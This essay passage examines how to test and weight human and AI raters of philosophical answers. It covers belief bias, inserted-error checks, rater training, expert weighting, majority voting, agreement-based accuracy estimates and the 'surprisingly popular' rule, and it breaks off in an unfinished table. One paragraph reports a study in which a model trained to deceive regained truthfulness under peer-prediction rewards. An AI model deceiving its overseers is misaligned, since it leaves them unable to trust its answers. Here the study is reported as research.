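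### Four kinds of item

The last column of the table gives something a rater can lack and still pass.

| Item | What it tests | What a rater can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and invalid arguments, some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones | Whether agreeing with a conclusion changes the rater's judgment of the logic | A sense of how plausible the premises are |
| Sound arguments, some with one inserted error | Whether the rater notices a bad step and can point to it | A sense of how much the error matters |
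| Two identical answers | Position bias if the rater must choose, attention if ties are allowed | Any ability to judge quality |
| An earlier pair in reverse order | Whether the same answer wins again | Accuracy |

When two answers are identical, they don't differ in quality, so a forced choice between them depends only on position and chance. A rater who picks the first answer in 15 of 20 such pairs has an estimated pull toward the first position of about 1.1 in the position-term model. But raters soon notice that the answers are the same and may then click at random, so it helps to change a few unimportant words in one of them.

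Reversed repeats detect noise and position bias, but they don't detect consistent mistakes, such as always choosing the more confident answer.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion seems true. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises are supposed to guarantee a conclusion. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives two examples with the same structure. In the first, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things aren't cigarettes. In the second, no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some cigarettes aren't addictive. Neither conclusion follows from its premises, but people often accept the first and usually reject the second.

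*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people called invalid syllogisms valid about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. People made the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid syllogism because its conclusion was unbelievable, less often. Language models show similar effects, so AI judges need the test too.

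*Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* reports that people were right 99% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 55% when they conflicted. An earlier study found 97% and 43%, so accuracy on the conflicting items was close to chance in both studies.

A test with only four pairs of questions can show that a group of raters is biased, but it reveals little about any one rater. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes such a test, which uses syllogisms. In each pair, belief agrees with logic in one item and conflicts with it in the other. A response counts as biased if the person gets the agreeing item right and the conflicting one wrong. Someone who guesses at random will do that on a quarter of the pairs, so they will score one out of four on average without being biased.

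Researchers also disagree about how belief affects reasoning. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) takes up an objection by Dube and colleagues, who argued that subtracting percentages can make it look as if belief makes people worse at logic. Suppose a rater accepts 92% of valid arguments and 66% of invalid ones when the conclusions are believable, and 69% and 31% when they are not. The gap is 38 points for unbelievable conclusions but only 26 for believable ones, so the rater seems worse at telling valid from invalid arguments with believable ones. But a standard statistical model of such choices finds that the rater is equally good at this in both cases, and accepts arguments on weaker evidence when their conclusions sound true.

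This difference affects how much averaging can help. If belief only makes raters more willing to accept conclusions they already hold, it works like a fixed bonus for those conclusions, and a panel with equal numbers on each side of a question can largely cancel it, much as swapping the order of answers cancels position bias. If belief also makes raters worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, balancing the panel can't recover the differences in quality that they missed.

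Cigarettes are a long way from population ethics, but an evaluator can write similar pairs about the disputed question itself:

- Every act that wrongs somebody is wrong. Creating a barely worthwhile life wrongs nobody. So creating one isn't wrong.
- Every act that benefits everybody is permissible. Creating a barely worthwhile life doesn't benefit everybody. So creating one isn't permissible.

Both arguments are invalid because a rule that all acts of one kind are wrong, or that they are all permissible, does not settle whether other acts are too. A rater who accepts only the argument whose conclusion they favour shows belief bias. The evaluator can detect this even though the moral question has no answer key, because they need to know only that both arguments are invalid.

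### Sound arguments with an inserted error

Errors in real answers are usually harder to spot than a bad syllogism. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions in which experts confirmed the reasoning or marked its flaws. The subjects include medicine, law, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar.

For one dataset of very hard science questions, an AI model drafted arguments for wrong answers. Experts, most with a relevant PhD, then tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. They changed 165 of the 198 drafts. They also had to make sure each argument had one clear first error, so that a rater's answer about where it was could be marked right or wrong.

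A philosopher could do the same by deleting a premise that an argument needs, or by changing the meaning of a word halfway through. A second philosopher would have to confirm that the original argument had neither flaw. Inserting a false premise is riskier, since philosophers may not agree that it is false. The set also needs some unaltered arguments, or a rater could pass by finding fault with everything.

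Missing errors seems to be a more common failing than rejecting correct answers. In the medical dataset, which consists mostly of questions an AI model had got wrong, the human baseline was a clinician working alone, who accepted 92% of the correct AI solutions but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. In the flawed cases where Recchia and colleagues compared explanations, the clinician named the same fault as the reference expert 34% of the time. The doctors who worked on the dataset could look things up and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

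A rater can therefore reject a bad argument without knowing what is wrong with it, so an evaluator should ask for the faulty step as well as the verdict. The same was true of AI judges in this study. GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models of early 2025 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones on the hard science questions, but clearly worse at identifying the error.

Errors were especially hard to identify when the argument reached the right conclusion. Programmers read explanations of whether a piece of code worked. When an explanation reached the wrong verdict, the fault that one programmer found matched the reference description 60% of the time. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was faulty, this fell to 26%. A correct verdict may have made the programmers less suspicious. The faults in these explanations may also have been vaguer, and Recchia and colleagues note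 that even skilled programmers often disagreed about them. Either way, a calibration set for philosophy should include bad arguments for conclusions that the raters accept, since raters are most likely to miss the flaws in those arguments.

Instructions can change the results too. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI had answered only 20% of the questions correctly. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with the AI 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. The other clinicians, who shared a second review of each question, stayed at 54%. An evaluator should therefore tell every rater the same thing about how many items contain errors.

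The answer key may be wrong. Neither clinician chose the official answer for 97 of the 319 medical questions, and the researchers left those questions out of their tests. Using them to screen raters might have excluded good ones.

### Hidden checks and short tests

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each person also saw two pairs of identical responses. Three earlier pairs appeared again with the two responses in reverse order, after at least 12 other items.

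Identical pairs got the top score in 46 of 48 ratings. On the reversed pairs, people repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never changed it by more than one point. Each person was fairly consistent, but different people agreed much less. Their agreement was 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

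Raters might be less consistent when choosing the better of two answers than when rating how similar they are. Similarity doesn't depend on order, so a habit of favouring the first answer has no obvious way to affect a similarity rating.

The study's third check tested for a suspected bias toward matching formatting. Three pairs had the same headings, bullet points and other formatting but different content. Raters scored their meaning as less similar than that of ordinary low-similarity pairs, yet gave them overall scores of 2.13, 2.50 and 2.63, compared with an average of 2.13 for the ordinary pairs. Three pairs are too few to prove much, but the idea is easy to adapt. To test whether raters favor confident prose, an evaluator could include a few pairs in which a confident answer has an obvious gap.

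Short tests are good at catching people who aren't reading but poor at measuring skill. Suppose a rater's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% during the work, and the evaluator flags anyone who gets fewer than four of five hidden items right. This check will miss the decline 34% of the time, and it will flag 26% of raters who are still at 80%. With 20 items and a pass mark of 15, these figures fall to 13% and 20%. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* used data from people who score classroom teaching to test whether a few scoring occasions are enough to estimate a rater's error, and warns that such estimates are unreliable.

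Screening tests for the same job have also been too easy. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments* simulated raters taking the tests that large research projects had used. On one test, a rater who could properly score half the items and guessed the rest at random had a 96% chance of passing. Raters who could properly score only 20% of items, and gave the most common mark on the rest, passed three tests 94%, 100% and 86% of the time. These figures assume that the test contains the usual mix of lessons, which makes the common marks likely to be right.

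A philosophical test in which most arguments are flawed would have the same weakness. Raters could not pass by always giving the same verdict if the test used equal numbers of flawed and intact arguments and required raters to do well on each kind separately.

### Training with feedback

The best-studied way to train raters is frame-of-reference training, which comes from workplaces, where managers and assessors rate people's performance. It teaches raters a common standard by having them practise rating and then telling them the right mark.

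*Beyond rating accuracy*, by Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, describes a version in which a session lasts about 45 minutes. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality, such as decisiveness, and describes behaviour that deserves a high or a low mark. Trainees rate someone in a practice video and compare their marks on a whiteboard. The trainer then explains which mark each quality should have received and why.

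*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and found that this training improves accuracy, the usual measure of whether it works. The gain depends on how researchers define accuracy, and it was among the largest for a measure of how well a rater's marks follow the real differences between the people they rate. That is close to what comparisons of AI answers require.

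Gorman and colleagues pooled four studies with 471 students, of whom 302 had the training and 169 spent the same time on a general video about assessment. The training helped most in recognising poor performance. Results differed little between the three universities that ran the sessions. However, everyone rated the same two videos, one of a strong candidate and one of a weak one, so the difference between strong and weak performance could partly be a difference between those two people.

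Practice may improve raters' accuracy more than explanation does. In an experiment described in *Rater training*, repeated practice ratings with feedback made raters more accurate, while the content of the training increased their agreement but not their accuracy. Evaluators often take rising agreement as a sign that training has worked, which would have been a mistake in this experiment.

An older approach taught raters about typical errors, such as marking too generously, and told them to avoid those errors. The results were inconsistent, and accuracy sometimes fell. Trainees seem to have learned to give lower marks whether or not the performance deserved them. Similarly, a rater warned about confident prose may start to mark down every confident answer, even when the confidence is justified.

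A more basic difficulty for philosophy is that the "right" marks in this research are expert opinions. In the studies that Gorman and colleagues pooled, three experienced graduate students watched each video and decided the marks together. If three philosophers decided the right mark for the hedged answer about barely worthwhile lives the same way, training would teach other raters to share their view, and the rise in agreement would look like success. It is safer to limit feedback to demonstrable faults, such as an invalid step or a misreading of the text, and let raters judge for themselves how serious an objection is.

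### Weighting raters by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model combines experts' estimates of unknown quantities, weighting each expert by their score on calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), officials relied on the model during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and analysts have also used it for public health and aviation safety.

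Experts typically give three numbers for each quantity: a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score measures how well that holds over $N$ questions:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

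Here $p_i$ is the share of true values that should fall in interval $i$, $s_i$ is the share that did, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, $C$ is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score:

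$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval $i$ covers. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, with $I$ averaged over the questions.

Suppose three experts each estimate ten percentages, and the plausible range is always 0 to 100%. The first row gives each expert's typical low value, median and high value.

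| | Wide ranges | Medium ranges | Narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | 10%, 40%, 80% | 20%, 40%, 60% | 35%, 40%, 45% |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.13 | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 38% | 61% | 1% |

Six of the ten true values fell outside the narrow ranges, which should have contained about nine, so the expert who gave them gets almost no weight despite sounding the best informed. The usual version of the model drops experts below a minimum calibration score and would probably give this expert none. The expert with medium ranges gets the most weight because their extra precision outweighs their somewhat poorer calibration.

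Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether the weights help by setting them with 80% of each study's calibration questions and checking the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The improvement came from precision, as the performance-weighted estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high.

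Other researchers had found weaker results when they left out one question at a time. In Clemen's analysis, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which wasn't statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. If one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, then after five heads and five tails their records are equally good, and their average forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the weighted forecast for tails falls to 32%. That forecast is then scored on the missing tail. Whichever result is removed, the weights shift toward the expert who thought it less likely.

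The reply is convincing about the test, but it also shows that the weights can be unstable. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. In the San Diego study, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights (0.61 against 0.36) on the questions used to set them, but did worse on new questions, regardless of how many had been used to set the weights. An evaluator with only ten calibration questions should be wary of large differences in weight.

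Raters of AI answers usually choose between two options, so their weights can be simpler. If raters make independent errors and a rater is right with probability $a$, the best weight for that rater's vote is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters.

### Whether the skill carries over

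All these methods assume that raters who do well on items with known answers will also do well on the rest. Even Cooke's model relies on this assumption. Cross-validation tests its weights only on other calibration questions, because analysts rarely learn the true values of the quantities they wanted to know about.

Suppose a panel has one rater who is right on 90% of calibration items and five who are right on 60%. If each rater is as accurate on philosophical comparisons as on calibration items, weighting votes by calibration results raises the panel's accuracy from 77% to 90%. If the strong rater is also only 60% accurate on philosophy, the weighted panel is right 60% of the time, compared with 68% under equal votes. These figures apply only if one answer really is better argued, even if nobody can prove which.

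Results on the Cognitive Reflection Test give a reason to doubt that skill on questions with known answers carries over strongly to resisting framing. The test uses short sums with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 comes to mind first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2010 study by Livengood and colleagues in which philosophers did better than other people on this test. Yet in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own experiment, framing swayed philosophers as much as it swayed other academics. The two studies tested different people, so they can't show whether the philosophers with the best scores resisted framing. But if the skill carried over strongly, philosophers as a group should have been swayed somewhat less.

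Training in logic doesn't transfer well to other tasks either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a 40-hour university course in formal logic that did not improve students' performance on the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. Formal logic is much closer to that task than syllogisms are to population ethics.

The skill of AI judges varies even among subjects with checkable answers. In tests by Recchia and colleagues, the model o3-mini was one of the best at finding errors in most subjects but did unusually poorly in law. Longer reasoning helps models a great deal in mathematics, but it hardly improved their ratings of conceptual arguments.

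Some errors, though, are the same wherever they occur. A rater who regularly fails to notice missing premises in calibration items will probably also overlook the one missing from the confident answer about barely worthwhile lives. There is some evidence that philosophers are better at catching such errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research from 1991 in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence, although people with that skill may be more likely to choose philosophy.

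Skill at a narrow task probably carries over to the same narrow task. An evaluator could use a rater's score at finding inserted errors to weight that rater's marks for whether a conclusion follows, and leave the marks for how serious an objection is unweighted. Giving each rater one overall weight would assume that skill at one task carries over to the others.

Selecting raters by test can also change the balance of opinion on a panel. Byrd, in *Great Minds do not Think Alike*, studied 1,299 people, including philosophers. Those who did better on reflection tests were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, and to favour harming one person to help others in the trolley problem. Most of the links between reflection and philosophical views were no longer detectable after Byrd controlled for other factors, but a screening test does not adjust for those factors. An evaluator should therefore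 record raters' views before screening and check whether the balance differs among those who pass.

An experiment could measure the transfer directly. Half the raters, chosen at random, would spend an hour judging syllogisms and finding inserted errors, with feedback, while the other half did something unrelated. All the raters would then judge new puzzles of the same kind, then invalid arguments about disputed questions, like the two about barely worthwhile lives, and finally pairs of answers to open questions.

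For the open questions, the evaluator would measure how much verdicts changed with order and wording, and how much marks for unfamiliar objections depended on the rater's existing view, neither of which requires an answer key. If training cut the gap between marks for welcome and unwelcome conclusions from 40 points to 20 on the puzzles, and from 30 to 25 on the open questions, the reductions would be 50% and 17%, so about a third of the benefit would have carried over. With 175 raters in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups.

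The same data would also show whether the untrained raters who do best on the puzzles are the steadiest on the open questions. They may be, perhaps because careful people tend to do well at both. That would justify choosing raters by their puzzle scores, or giving high scorers' ratings more weight, even if an hour of practice had no effect on how anyone judged philosophy.

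## What corrected ratings can show when no answer can be checked

Suppose an evaluator applies all five remedies to the two answers about barely worthwhile lives. A large panel compares plain versions of the answers in both orders and under several wordings, without knowing who wrote them. The raters, who have all passed a calibration test, score the reasoning separately from the conclusion. 60% prefer the confident answer. The order of the answers can no longer explain this result, but a mistake shared by most of the raters still could.

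### What each remedy takes out of a rating

The simple formula for a rating had three terms: the answer's merit $m$, the raters' shared bias $b$ and random error $e$. Sorting out the remedies takes two more. When an answer appears in a particular order and wording $c$, rater $i$ gives it the score

$$x_{ic} = m + b + u_i + p_c + e_{ic}$$

where $u_i$ is the bias peculiar to rater $i$ and $p_c$ is the effect of the presentation. A taste for confident prose belongs to $b$ if most raters have it and to $u_i$ if only a few do. It doesn't belong to $p_c$, because an answer keeps its tone whatever the order or the instructions.

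| Remedy | Terms it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | The part of $p_c$ that comes from order | The information lost when order decides a verdict |
| Several framings | The part of $p_c$ that comes from wording | Any slant that all the chosen wordings have in common |
| Hiding source and style | The parts of $b$ and $u_i$ that depend on names, tone or layout | Cues that are part of the argument |
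| Scoring reasoning separately | The parts of $b$ and $u_i$ that come from agreeing with the conclusion | Beliefs about disputed premises |
| Calibration tasks | $u_i$ and $e_{ic}$, and $b$ where the same error shows up on items with known answers | Shared errors that arise only on open questions |

Averaging over many raters and a balanced set of presentations brings the last three terms close to zero. This leaves $m + b$, but we can't tell from the ratings how much of that sum is $m$ and how much is $b$.

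Consistency checks are still worth running. A panel's verdict should stay the same under a different order, an equivalent wording, a repeat on another day and a new set of similar raters. If it changes, either something other than merit is deciding it or the answers are too close for the panel to separate. A trustworthy verdict must pass these checks, but passing them isn't enough, because $b$ is the same in every check.

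AI judges can be consistent and still wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small AI judges scored 300 answers to ordinary questions three times each. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The raters agreed almost perfectly with one another, which makes them a reasonable standard on easy questions. On the question about barely worthwhile lives, the evaluator would have no such standard to compare the judge's consistent scores with.

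### A majority of 101 raters

Suppose the hedged answer really is better argued, but after all the corrections each rater still has a 60% chance of preferring the confident one, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of 101 raters picks the wrong answer is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

A panel of 11 would be wrong about 75% of the time, so adding raters makes the result less accurate. This follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If independent voters are each right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. As *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) points out, the theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong slightly more often than right, the majority can do much worse than any of them.

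Suppose instead that the confident answer is better argued and each rater has a 60% chance of recognising this. Every split of the votes is as likely as before, so no number of votes can be evidence for one explanation over the other. More votes only give a more precise estimate of how often raters prefer the confident answer.

A majority can still be evidence if the evaluator has a reason, independent of the votes, to trust the raters. For example, an evaluator might start with no opinion about the two answers, but believe that raters lean 60–40 towards the better answer on 80% of questions like this one, and 60–40 towards the worse answer on the other 20%. A single vote for the confident answer then makes it 56% likely to be the better one. A clear majority among 101 raters makes it 80% likely, and even a million raters can't raise that further, because the evaluator is only 80% sure that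 raters lean towards the better answer on this question. That trust has to be based on something other than the votes. Calibration tasks are the obvious source, but nobody has yet measured how far skill on them carries over to open questions.

Independent errors are also a generous assumption, especially for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth about

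$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Neither figure accounts for errors the judges share with most people, because the answer key was itself the majority opinion of 100 people. If most of them misread a sentence, their misreading became the correct answer.

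### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians have long tried to judge raters without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate, without the true entries, how often the people who compile patients' records make mistakes. Their method relies on the pattern of agreement between raters. A case with three raters shows why this can work.

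The three raters judge many pairs of answers. Rater $i$ picks the better answer with probability $a_i$, whichever answer that is. Write $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, and let $r_{ij}$ be the share of pairs on which raters $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, $r_{ij} = c_i c_j$, and so

$$c_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

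Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three values of $r$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. These give $c_1 = 0.8$, so the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which requires no checked answers, gives 80% for the second rater and 70% for the third.

With more raters and more possible labels, a computer reaches the estimates by repeating two steps, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). The first uses the current best guess at the true labels to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error. The second recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with fewer estimated errors. The results can be more accurate than a majority vote when raters have different patterns of error.

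But the formula gives $c_1^2$, so $c_1$ could also be −0.8. Raters who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as raters who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Analysts choose the higher accuracies because they assume that most raters do better than chance, an assumption that is false in the example with 101 raters.

The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls its key assumption. Suppose two raters trained in the same department always give the same verdict and are right 60% of the time, while a third, independent rater is right 90% of the time. The third rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs. Because the formula treats the two colleagues' agreement as evidence of accuracy, it estimates that they are right 100% of the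 time and the third rater 58%.

This mistake is likely with philosophical raters. Those who believe an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone will tend to favour the same answers on many questions in population ethics, and so will those who reject that belief. The larger or more uniform group will look more accurate. The method also needs many questions on which each rater's error rates stay roughly the same, but a philosopher may be careful with questions about knowledge and hasty with questions about ethics. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's model and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the performance gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights were calculated from the correct labels.

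### The answer that is more popular than people expect

Another method collects one more piece of information from each rater. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes because it is a large, famous city. People who said yes and people who said no were about equally confident, so giving more weight to confident votes didn't correct the majority's answer.

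The researchers also asked what share of other people would say yes. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its share of the votes, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues' rule is to choose the surprisingly popular answer whether or not it has a majority.

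On 490 questions with known answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the state capitals alone, it made 48% fewer. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups. The predictions help find those groups.

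Choosing the surprisingly popular answer, the one that gets more votes than raters predicted, can correct a bias that nearly all the raters share, as long as they know about it. Suppose a confident answer wins 75% of the votes against a hedged one when it is better argued and 55% when it is worse, and every rater knows these figures. If the hedged answer is better, the confident one gets 55%. Ideal raters who begin with no opinion would predict about 65% for the confident answer on average, so the hedged answer is surprisingly popular and correctly wins. If the raters don't know about the bias and believe that the better answer gets 60% of the votes, they will predict about 50% for each. The confident answer's 55% then exceeds the prediction, and the rule picks the wrong answer.

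Prelec and colleagues recommend the method for questions that can't be checked, including judgments of artistic merit and disputes in history and law. It could well help in philosophy when one side knows an argument that the other hasn't heard. A rater who has studied the objection about a huge population may expect to be outvoted by people who have never heard of it, much like someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

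Comparing people's votes with their predictions of how others will vote is less promising when everyone knows the arguments and weighs them differently. The method is guaranteed to work only if the votes would split differently if the other answer were correct, and raters know roughly how. More people would say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it were. But philosophers dispute whether more people would think it wrong to create a barely worthwhile life if it really were wrong. If they wouldn't, the gap between votes and predictions only shows how well raters know their colleagues' opinions. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't do better than the evidence people have, so it fails if that evidence misleads everyone.

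A related approach, peer prediction, rewards people or models for answers that help predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give a source's answer $A_s$ the score

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

where $A_t$ is another participant's answer and a separate model estimates the probabilities. They prove that if all the participants share the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays better. Rewards of this kind restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. But the method targets lies, and a panel that sincerely shares a mistake is already honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes the underlying assumption explicit, which is that each respondent receives a noisy signal of the truth. On philosophical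 questions, that is often what people dispute.

### What a flipped verdict means

Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer when asked whether creating such a life is wrong, but a hedged one when asked whether it is permissible, with the answers reworded to fit each question. The two questions are equivalent, so something has gone wrong. Philosophers and AI researchers would disagree about what went wrong and what to do with the rating.

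One view is that people can judge arguments even where they can't judge conclusions. On this view, the rater has misjudged an argument, and the separate scores may show which one. If the score for the huge-population objection changed with the wording, someone can ask the rater why. If only the overall preference changed, the evaluator can keep the scores and discard the preference. The agreement among expert raters described earlier gives this view some support. Cooper and colleagues add that many of the disagreements arose because a text left its background unclear, which better-prepared material could fix.

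Better material wouldn't help when a position depends entirely on a disputed claim, such as that God exists, and a critique simply denies that claim. To score the critique's strength, a rater has to take a side on the claim, much as they do on the confident answer's missing premise.

A more sceptical view is that the rater had no opinion before being asked, so there is nothing to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues found raters who seemed to be in this position, and Knobe's account of conflicting intuitions also suggests this. On this view, the average of the two verdicts reflects only the effect of the wordings, and more ratings would only measure that effect more precisely. This seems plausible for someone who has never thought about population ethics, but much less so for a philosopher who has defended a position for twenty years. Even a newcomer with no view about the conclusion, though,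 can correctly notice that the confident answer doesn't address the population objection.

A third view treats the flip as a sign of unfinished thinking. Philosophers often revise both their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, wants AI systems to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection. On questions such as whether pigs may be used in medical experiments, Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral ideas, though we can still care that they are extended in our way. If so, a judgment that stays stable under reflection is itself the goal, and there is no further fact for it to get wrong.

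An evaluator who accepts this should show the rater both wordings, allow plenty of time and let the rater revise both verdicts. But reflection may lead to different verdicts depending on where it starts. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that can tell that a person will answer A if it presents a question one way and B if it presents it another way, so whoever chooses the presentation also chooses the answer. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, order still swayed the philosophers who reflected for a minute or two.

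An experiment could test for this by randomly assigning raters to start with one wording or the other, then letting them reflect on both for as long as they like. If the two groups reach the same spread of opinion, reflection has probably removed the effect of the starting point. If their opinions still differ, the raters haven't reached an equilibrium that an evaluator could treat as theirs. People may also settle on different views for reasons unrelated to wording, as Carlsmith accepts, and then the evaluator has to decide whose reflection counts.

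The computer engineer Wei Dai is more pessimistic. We know what makes a mathematical proof correct, but we have no similar understanding of philosophical reasoning, which is the problem metaphilosophy studies. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time often had six fingers. Anyone can spot a bad hand at a glance, so developers had easy feedback, and the hands have since improved a lot. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognise, and good examples of philosophy are slow to produce.

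In Wei Dai's view, a flip shows that something is wrong but not which verdict is mistaken, and a stable verdict might be no better. Ratings also capture only part of what philosophers do. Philosophers evaluate arguments, but they also think of new ones, and what they learn changes how they do both. A panel that rates two existing answers can't report that the decisive objection is missing from both.

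In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Under this proposal, philosophers would grade AIs on competence rather than agreement, the best AIs would grade the next generation, and people would trust conclusions that different models converged on.

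Convergence is good evidence only if the models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and still made many of the same mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog suggests deliberately making the models differ, for example in how much weight they give to intuitions, which should help. But Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that careful reflection may make beliefs coherent without correcting wrong starting points. Models trained on the same human writing could easily share those starting points.

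### What selection does to the bias that remains

A small bias shared by the raters may do little harm in a published comparison. It does more harm in training, where developers generate many answers and reinforce the ones with the highest scores. An answer can score highly because it is good, because it appeals to the raters' bias, or by luck, and training reinforces high-scoring answers whatever the reason.

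Suppose merit, shared bias and noise vary independently between answers, each following a normal distribution with standard deviations $\sigma_m$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, its expected merit above the average answer is

$$E_N \times \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $E_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for $N = 100$. Replacing $\sigma_m^2$ with $\sigma_b^2$ on top gives the expected gain in bias. The table shows what happens with 100 answers. In the last row, merit and bias have a correlation of −0.6, which changes the formula slightly.

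| | Gain in merit | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
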